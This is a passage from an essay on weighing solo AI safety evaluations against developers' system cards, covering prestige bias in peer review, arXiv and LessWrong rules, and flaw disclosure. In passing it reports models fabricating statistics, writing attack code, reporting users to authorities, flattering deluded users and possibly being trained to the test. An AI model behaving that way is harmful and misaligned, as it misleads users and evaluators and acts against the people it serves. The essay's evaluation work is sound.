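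The fellow also reported a direct conflict with Anthropic's system card, but both claims can be true. Anthropic said in the card that Sonnet 4.6 made things up less often than before. The fellow had used a second tool, SURF, which searches for the prompts that most reliably trigger a failure, and 72% of the 106 violations it found in Sonnet 4.6 were fabrications. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of four Claude models by SURF's count but the best of seven models by Petri's. A search like SURF's will find many fabrications if they are easy to provoke, even if they are rare in ordinary use, so its results don't measure how often the model fabricates.

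The comparison also calls for care because the fellow used Opus 4.6 to work out which findings the study and the cards had each missed. Five cards come to 676 pages, and if the model overlooked a passage, the study would report as new a finding that the company had already published.

One reader suggested in reply that fabrication be scored separately, since inventing a statistic may be a failure of ability more than of values. Another worried that Anthropic trains Claude with methods much like Petri, in which case good results would mainly show that Claude had been trained for the test. The fellow had asked an employee on the relevant Anthropic team, who thought the methods were different enough for the results to be interesting. That is reassuring, but it is second-hand and comes from the company under test. Only Anthropic could settle the question properly, by publishing how it trains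 Claude or by testing versions trained without those methods.

### Does more evidence make the card more credible?

Developers and their defenders can make a simple case for trusting the card:

1. The developer has more evidence about its model than any outsider.
2. The card passes that evidence on to readers.
3. The evidence supports the card's conclusions.
4. So readers should trust the card's conclusions over an outsider's.

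The developer nearly always has more evidence than a solo researcher. The exceptions are failures the developer never looked for, such as Opus 4.5's attack code, and one outsider can find those in an afternoon.

Readers receive only part of this evidence. For a private test, they get a score and a paragraph of description, and have to trust the company for the rest. Having the most evidence doesn't make a company credible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its own emissions data, and the drug company Merck, which hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both firms knew more about their products than their critics did. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done anything comparable, but these examples show why readers can't treat evidence they haven't seen like evidence they have.

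How well the evidence supports the conclusions varies within a single system card. A claim like "Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time" is little more than a measurement. "The remaining risk is acceptable" depends on a threshold, a theory of how people would misuse the model, and the assumption that the tests brought out its full ability. Stein-Perlman's complaint was about claims like the second.

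The argument is therefore strong for particular findings that need special access, such as what a model can do without safeguards or what its reasoning contains, and stronger still when the finding embarrasses the company, but it is weak for general claims that a model is safe.

### Does having less to gain make the outsider more credible?

People who distrust the companies argue that readers should trust an outsider's findings over the developer's, because an author with less to gain chooses and reports tests more fairly. That is probably true on average, but some outsiders are looking for a job, selling something or trying to please an audience. Even those who aren't get more attention for contradicting a 200-page official document than for agreeing with it, which may be why the fabrication finding was presented as a conflict with Anthropic's card when it wasn't really one.

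The argument also holds only if a finding's credibility depends mainly on the author's fairness. A better motive wouldn't have fixed the constitution study, which had counts that didn't match, relied on one company's judges and ran most scenarios only once.

The author's fairness matters more for some claims than for others, and this determines where the argument applies. The 600 lines of attack code are either in the transcript or not, so the fellow's motives hardly matter. Fairness matters far more where an author has discretion, such as over which result to put in the headline. Anthropic had a reason to make the bad news about Mythos 5 inconspicuous and Simula had none, so Simula is more credible on whether the card's summary matches its contents.

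Developers also have a lot of discretion in how they rank rival models. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind's documents for Gemini 3 Pro include some scores for competitors' models that Google took from the competitors' published figures and didn't check itself. An outsider with no favourite can run every model in the same harness, but that advantage disappears if one company's models do all the grading.

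| Claim | More credible source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The released model will do a certain harmful thing | Solo study with transcripts | Anyone can read the reply and repeat the test |
| The model could do something dangerous without its safeguards | System card | Only the developer and its invited testers can remove them |
| A certain part of the training improved the model's behaviour | System card, if it reports the experiment | Only the developer can train the model without that part |
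| One company's model behaves better than another's | Solo study, with the same harness and mixed judges | Each developer has a favourite |
| The card's summary reflects its findings | An outside reader | The company chose what to emphasise |
| The model is safe enough to release | Neither alone | The claim depends on private evidence and on how much risk is acceptable |

The last claim is the one most readers care about. A solo study can't establish it, because ruling out rare and catastrophic failures takes access and money that one person doesn't have. A system card can support it only if the company states its threshold before testing and shows how the results compare. A solo study can still provide evidence against it. If a developer's case for release rests on the model refusing malicious requests, the company needs to explain even a single transcript in which the model complies, regardless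 of who found it.

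## How readers and institutions judge an author without an affiliation

A transcript of a model writing attack code is equally damaging evidence whoever obtained it, but many readers decide whether to read it by looking at the author's name and employer.

### Affiliation as a shortcut

Most readers don't have time to check a study. To verify Parikh's results on 60 models, for example, a reader would have to read and regrade a sample of the conversations and rerun some of the scenes. Readers can more quickly look for an affiliation such as "Cornell Tech", which suggests that an institution thought the author competent, that colleagues could question the work, and that there is somewhere to complain if the data were invented. An unaffiliated evaluator may be just as careful, but a stranger can't tell that from the byline.

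Judging an evaluation by its author's affiliation is reasonable when readers can't check the evidence, such as when the author withholds transcripts that contain a recipe for a weapon. Readers then have to trust the author, and it helps to know that the author answers to somebody. Relying on affiliation is much less reasonable when the author has published everything.

Suppose that 70% of safety studies from known institutions are sound, compared with 40% of those by unaffiliated authors. A reader reruns some of a study's published prompts and gets the reported behaviour, which happens with 90% of sound studies and 15% of unsound ones. Her confidence that the study is sound should rise to 93% if it came from an institution and 80% if its author is unaffiliated. If the study also passes a second, unrelated check of the same strength, perhaps on the grading, the figures become 99% and 96%,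 and the gap due to affiliation has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 3.

The mistake is to go on marking an author down, or up, after reading the work. Expert reviewers seem to do this quite often.

### How much a name is worth

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) measured the effect of authors' names on reviews at a computer science conference. The researchers randomly split reviewers into a single-blind group, who could see who had written each paper and where the authors worked, and a double-blind group, who couldn't. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group, so the researchers could treat the double-blind scores as a measure of a paper's quality and work out how the names affected the single-blind scores.

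In single-blind review, where reviewers can see who wrote a paper, papers with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook had 2.1 times the odds of a positive review compared with other papers of similar quality. The odds were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author and 1.58 times as high for papers from a top-50 university. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive review would have about a 41% chance with an author at one of those companies, and about a 35% chance with a famous author or one at a top-50 university. Two of the three researchers who ran the study worked at Google, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that reviewers favored those companies.

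The experiment has weaknesses. Reviewers partly chose what they reviewed, and it ended before the final decisions. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

Once the researchers had allowed for famous institutions, papers written mostly by academics did no better than other papers (the multiplier was 1.07, well within chance). This suggests that reviewers were rewarding a few well-known institutions more than academic affiliations in general, which may encourage solo evaluators. But the other papers came from companies and governments as well as people with no affiliation, so the study can't show how unaffiliated authors fared.

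*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) varied the author name shown on a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A finance journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The table covers 313 reviewers who agreed before seeing any name and then received one of three versions.

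| Name on the manuscript | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "minor revision" or "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were also less likely than those who saw no name to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although both groups had the same data.

Smith and Inoua work at the same university, so this experiment measures the effect of fame rather than affiliation. Another group of reviewers agreed to review the paper after learning from the invitation that Inoua was the author. They were milder, and their verdicts didn't differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name. A solo evaluator's readers may resemble this group, since they also choose to read work by someone they don't know.

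The older experiments that Tomkins and colleagues describe had conflicting results. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and invented institutions without prestige. Editors and reviewers recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for what they called serious flaws in method. Some of those eight might also have been rejected under their real authors' names, because reviewers disagree so much. In Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 papers at an economics journal, however, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were.

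There is therefore fairly good evidence that fame helps an author, but only thin evidence that having no affiliation hurts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* reports that controlled studies are few, often cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions, which is a reason for caution about both claims.

### arXiv and peer review

A solo evaluator who wants researchers to find her study will probably try to post it on arXiv, the free server where computer scientists share papers before peer review. Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough for a first submission. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026).

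This removes a privilege that solo evaluators never had, but they are still at a slight disadvantage. A doctoral student can ask her supervisor for an endorsement, while someone working alone may have to write to a stranger whose paper they cite. The endorser only has to judge whether the author or paper belongs in the field and doesn't have to check the results, so a study's presence on arXiv is very weak evidence that it is right.

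Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited how many papers each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap. Submissions reached 40,363 in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and AI tools now let one person produce more papers. The Insider reports that the limit is two papers a month, including rejected ones. Few solo evaluators finish more than two careful studies a month, so the limit should affect them little.

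Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv can lose access for a year, which would be a serious setback for a researcher without an affiliation. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the research-integrity expert Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell fake research, and because authors can appeal. A solo evaluator who checks her references is unlikely to be suspended, but she has no co-author to catch a bad citation she misses.

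The rule most likely to keep out solo work is arXiv's restriction on review articles and position papers in computer science. arXiv accepts them only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to a news item on techyes. Previously, moderators could use their discretion. An essay about gaps in a system card might well count as a position paper, but a study with its own test results shouldn't.

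Double-blind peer review ought to help an unknown author, but reviewers can often find her name by searching for a study that is already online. Seeber and Bacchelli's *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (2017) found newcomers under-represented at computer science conferences where reviewers could see names, though those conferences may also differ from the others in other ways. One acceptance or rejection means little under either system. At WSDM, the correlation between two double-blind reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. The developer may also replace the model before the review is finished.

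### A critique that LessWrong rejected

The forum LessWrong, where a contractor revealed who had paid for FrontierMath, is another natural place to publish. In February 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a user wrote a long critique of its system card for the forum. LessWrong automatically rejected it for relying on AI-generated text. The author had disclosed in a note at the end that four AI models had helped to draft the piece, check its facts and look for weaknesses in its arguments.

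At least some of the critique was accurate. It gave the card's figures for prompt injection correctly and fairly added that Anthropic hadn't seen the same pattern in its other tests. Its repeated complaints that Anthropic had proposed no solution to a problem or hadn't investigated its cause are harder to check, because a reader has to search all 213 pages of the card to confirm that something is missing. AI models can overlook a passage, so it matters whether a person searched too.

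LessWrong's moderators wrote in a 2026 rules update, *New LessWrong Editor, Also an Update to Our LLM Policy*, that they want readers to be able to treat a post as testimony, meaning that the author believes each sentence and can defend it. If a model wrote a sentence, the author may discover that she isn't confident in it when someone asks for her reasons.

The moderators allow light editing by AI, AI-assisted research, and word-for-word translation for people who don't write English fluently. Established users can include other AI text in labelled blocks. First-time users face a nearly complete ban, and the software rejects posts that score too high on an automatic detector.

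Several users objected. One, who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them up, asked for a label showing how much AI had contributed. A moderator replied that readers of a post marked "50% AI written" still wouldn't know which statements reflected the author's own experience. Another moderator would mainly trust AI-assisted writing from people who had written several highly rated posts, or obviously could. That is sensible, but a newcomer can't build such a record until a post is accepted.

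There are strong reasons for these gates. Volunteers do much of the moderating, and a flood of plausible but empty papers would bury good work, including solo work. Another reason applies particularly to safety evaluations. Readers assume that a study's sole author read the transcripts, but if a model ran the tests, graded the replies and wrote the report, perhaps nobody read them.

Endorsers and AI detectors can still exclude true findings, because they don't check whether a result is correct. This mostly affects people who have no contacts in the field or find writing hard. On balance the rules seem defensible, as long as readers don't treat a rejection as a judgment of the evidence. A solo evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing the prose herself and using AI for code. If her paper is rejected anyway, she can post it on her own site, although fewer people will see it.

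### What can replace an affiliation

A track record is the nearest substitute for an affiliation. Readers can check whether other people have confirmed an author's earlier studies. This also works for pseudonymous authors who have used the same name long enough for some of their claims to be proved right or wrong. A new pseudonym, or a new account under a real name, has no record to check.

A track record is limited evidence, however, because someone who is good at finding jailbreaks may be poor at statistics. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there were no clear frameworks showing which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in which areas. Readers can also trust a record too much. Huber and colleagues think Smith's earlier work led reviewers to assume that the new paper was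 good too. A well-known solo evaluator could benefit in the same way.

Named outside reviewers make a paper more credible if the author explains what each reviewer did. "Thanks to Dr Smith for comments" could mean that Dr Smith read only the introduction. "Dr Smith regraded 50 transcripts without seeing my grades and disagreed on four" is evidence that the grades are reliable, and readers can ask Dr Smith to confirm it.

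Replication is better still, because it tests the result directly and doesn't require anyone to know who the author is. If someone unconnected to the author gets the same result with the published prompts and code, fabrication and simple mistakes become much less likely explanations. Rerunning the study with new prompts is a harder test, since it also shows whether the finding depended on the author's wording.

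A developer's confirmation is also strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest, while a denial is much weaker evidence. A company may ignore a report because it is busy, so its silence shouldn't count for or against the report.

Finally, readers can look at how an author handles mistakes. In the discussion of LessWrong's rules, one commenter said that he was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which he dictated and Claude tidied up, and that he hadn't noticed the results being worse than his normal writing. He later said that he had reread them, found them "basically useless" and was rewriting everything by hand. He posted the correction so that his earlier comment wouldn't stand as false evidence. Another user immediately asked how he could have failed to notice, but the admission gives readers a good reason to believe him next time. A solo evaluator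 can do the same by putting a dated correction at the top of her study and keeping the original numbers visible.

### One finding that held up, and one that needed qualifying

Theo Browne's SnitchBench suggested that Claude wasn't the only model that would report its user to the authorities, and Simon Willison reproduced the finding when he recreated the test.

Anthropic's own system card supported the part of Browne's claim about Claude, and Willison could test the part about other models himself, so Browne's credentials mattered little. The claim was also modest, covering only what models would do in a scenario that gave them evidence of wrongdoing and a way to report it. Neither Browne's test nor Willison's shows how often a model would report someone in ordinary use.

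Readers could reasonably doubt the judge, the simulated user and the use of the API in Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench. The Princeton team found that the judge agreed fairly well with human graders. The other two doubts proved justified, because Claude 4 Sonnet did much better with other simulated users, and ChatGPT-4o did much better in the ordinary chat window than through the API.

Spiral-Bench therefore held up as a method, but its ranking needs qualifications that a single score doesn't show. Paech deserves credit for this because he released the code and chat logs that let others examine his work, and he joined the Princeton team that found one of its main limits. Readers have better reason to trust a result when its author helps test it than when its author has an affiliation.

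Other researchers checked both findings without waiting for a developer to confirm them, which was possible because anyone could rerun the tests. Such checks are harder when the finding is a jailbreak that would be dangerous to publish, or when the developer may change the model before anyone else tries it.

### Reporting a flaw to the developer

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so and then publishes. AI has no equally settled practice. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his own procedure for AI flaws as "write research paper, upload to arXiv". He said it was often unclear whom to tell, because a flaw in a model's API can also affect every company that builds products on it.

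Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented an alternative called coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the process for disclosing software vulnerabilities to AI, where people may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Stanford HAI describes four parts: fuller documentation of each model, automated verification of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for the model.

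Such a scheme is useful to a solo evaluator because it leaves a record. A dated report shows what she claimed before anyone responded, and verification means that someone else has reproduced the behaviour. If the developer objects, a third party's ruling is more useful to readers than two opposing blog posts.

The record also protects her credibility after the developer fixes the problem. If nobody else can make her jailbreak work a month after she publishes it, readers may conclude that she exaggerated or invented it. If the developer has confirmed the report and dated the fix, they will know why the prompt now fails.

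Even without a common scheme, an independent researcher can send the developer her transcripts and settings, give a publication date that leaves reasonable time for a fix, and publish the reply alongside the study. The reply will often show whether the company disputes the facts or only her interpretation. She should avoid promising silence in exchange for a reply, since that would give the developer control over publication.

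This works best for flaws that are either present or absent, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard, and less well for tendencies. Rumman Chowdhury, who gave the workshop's keynote, pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to identify their harms precisely. If Paech had reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT-4o was too agreeable with deluded users, the company could have accepted every transcript and still disputed how much agreement is too much.
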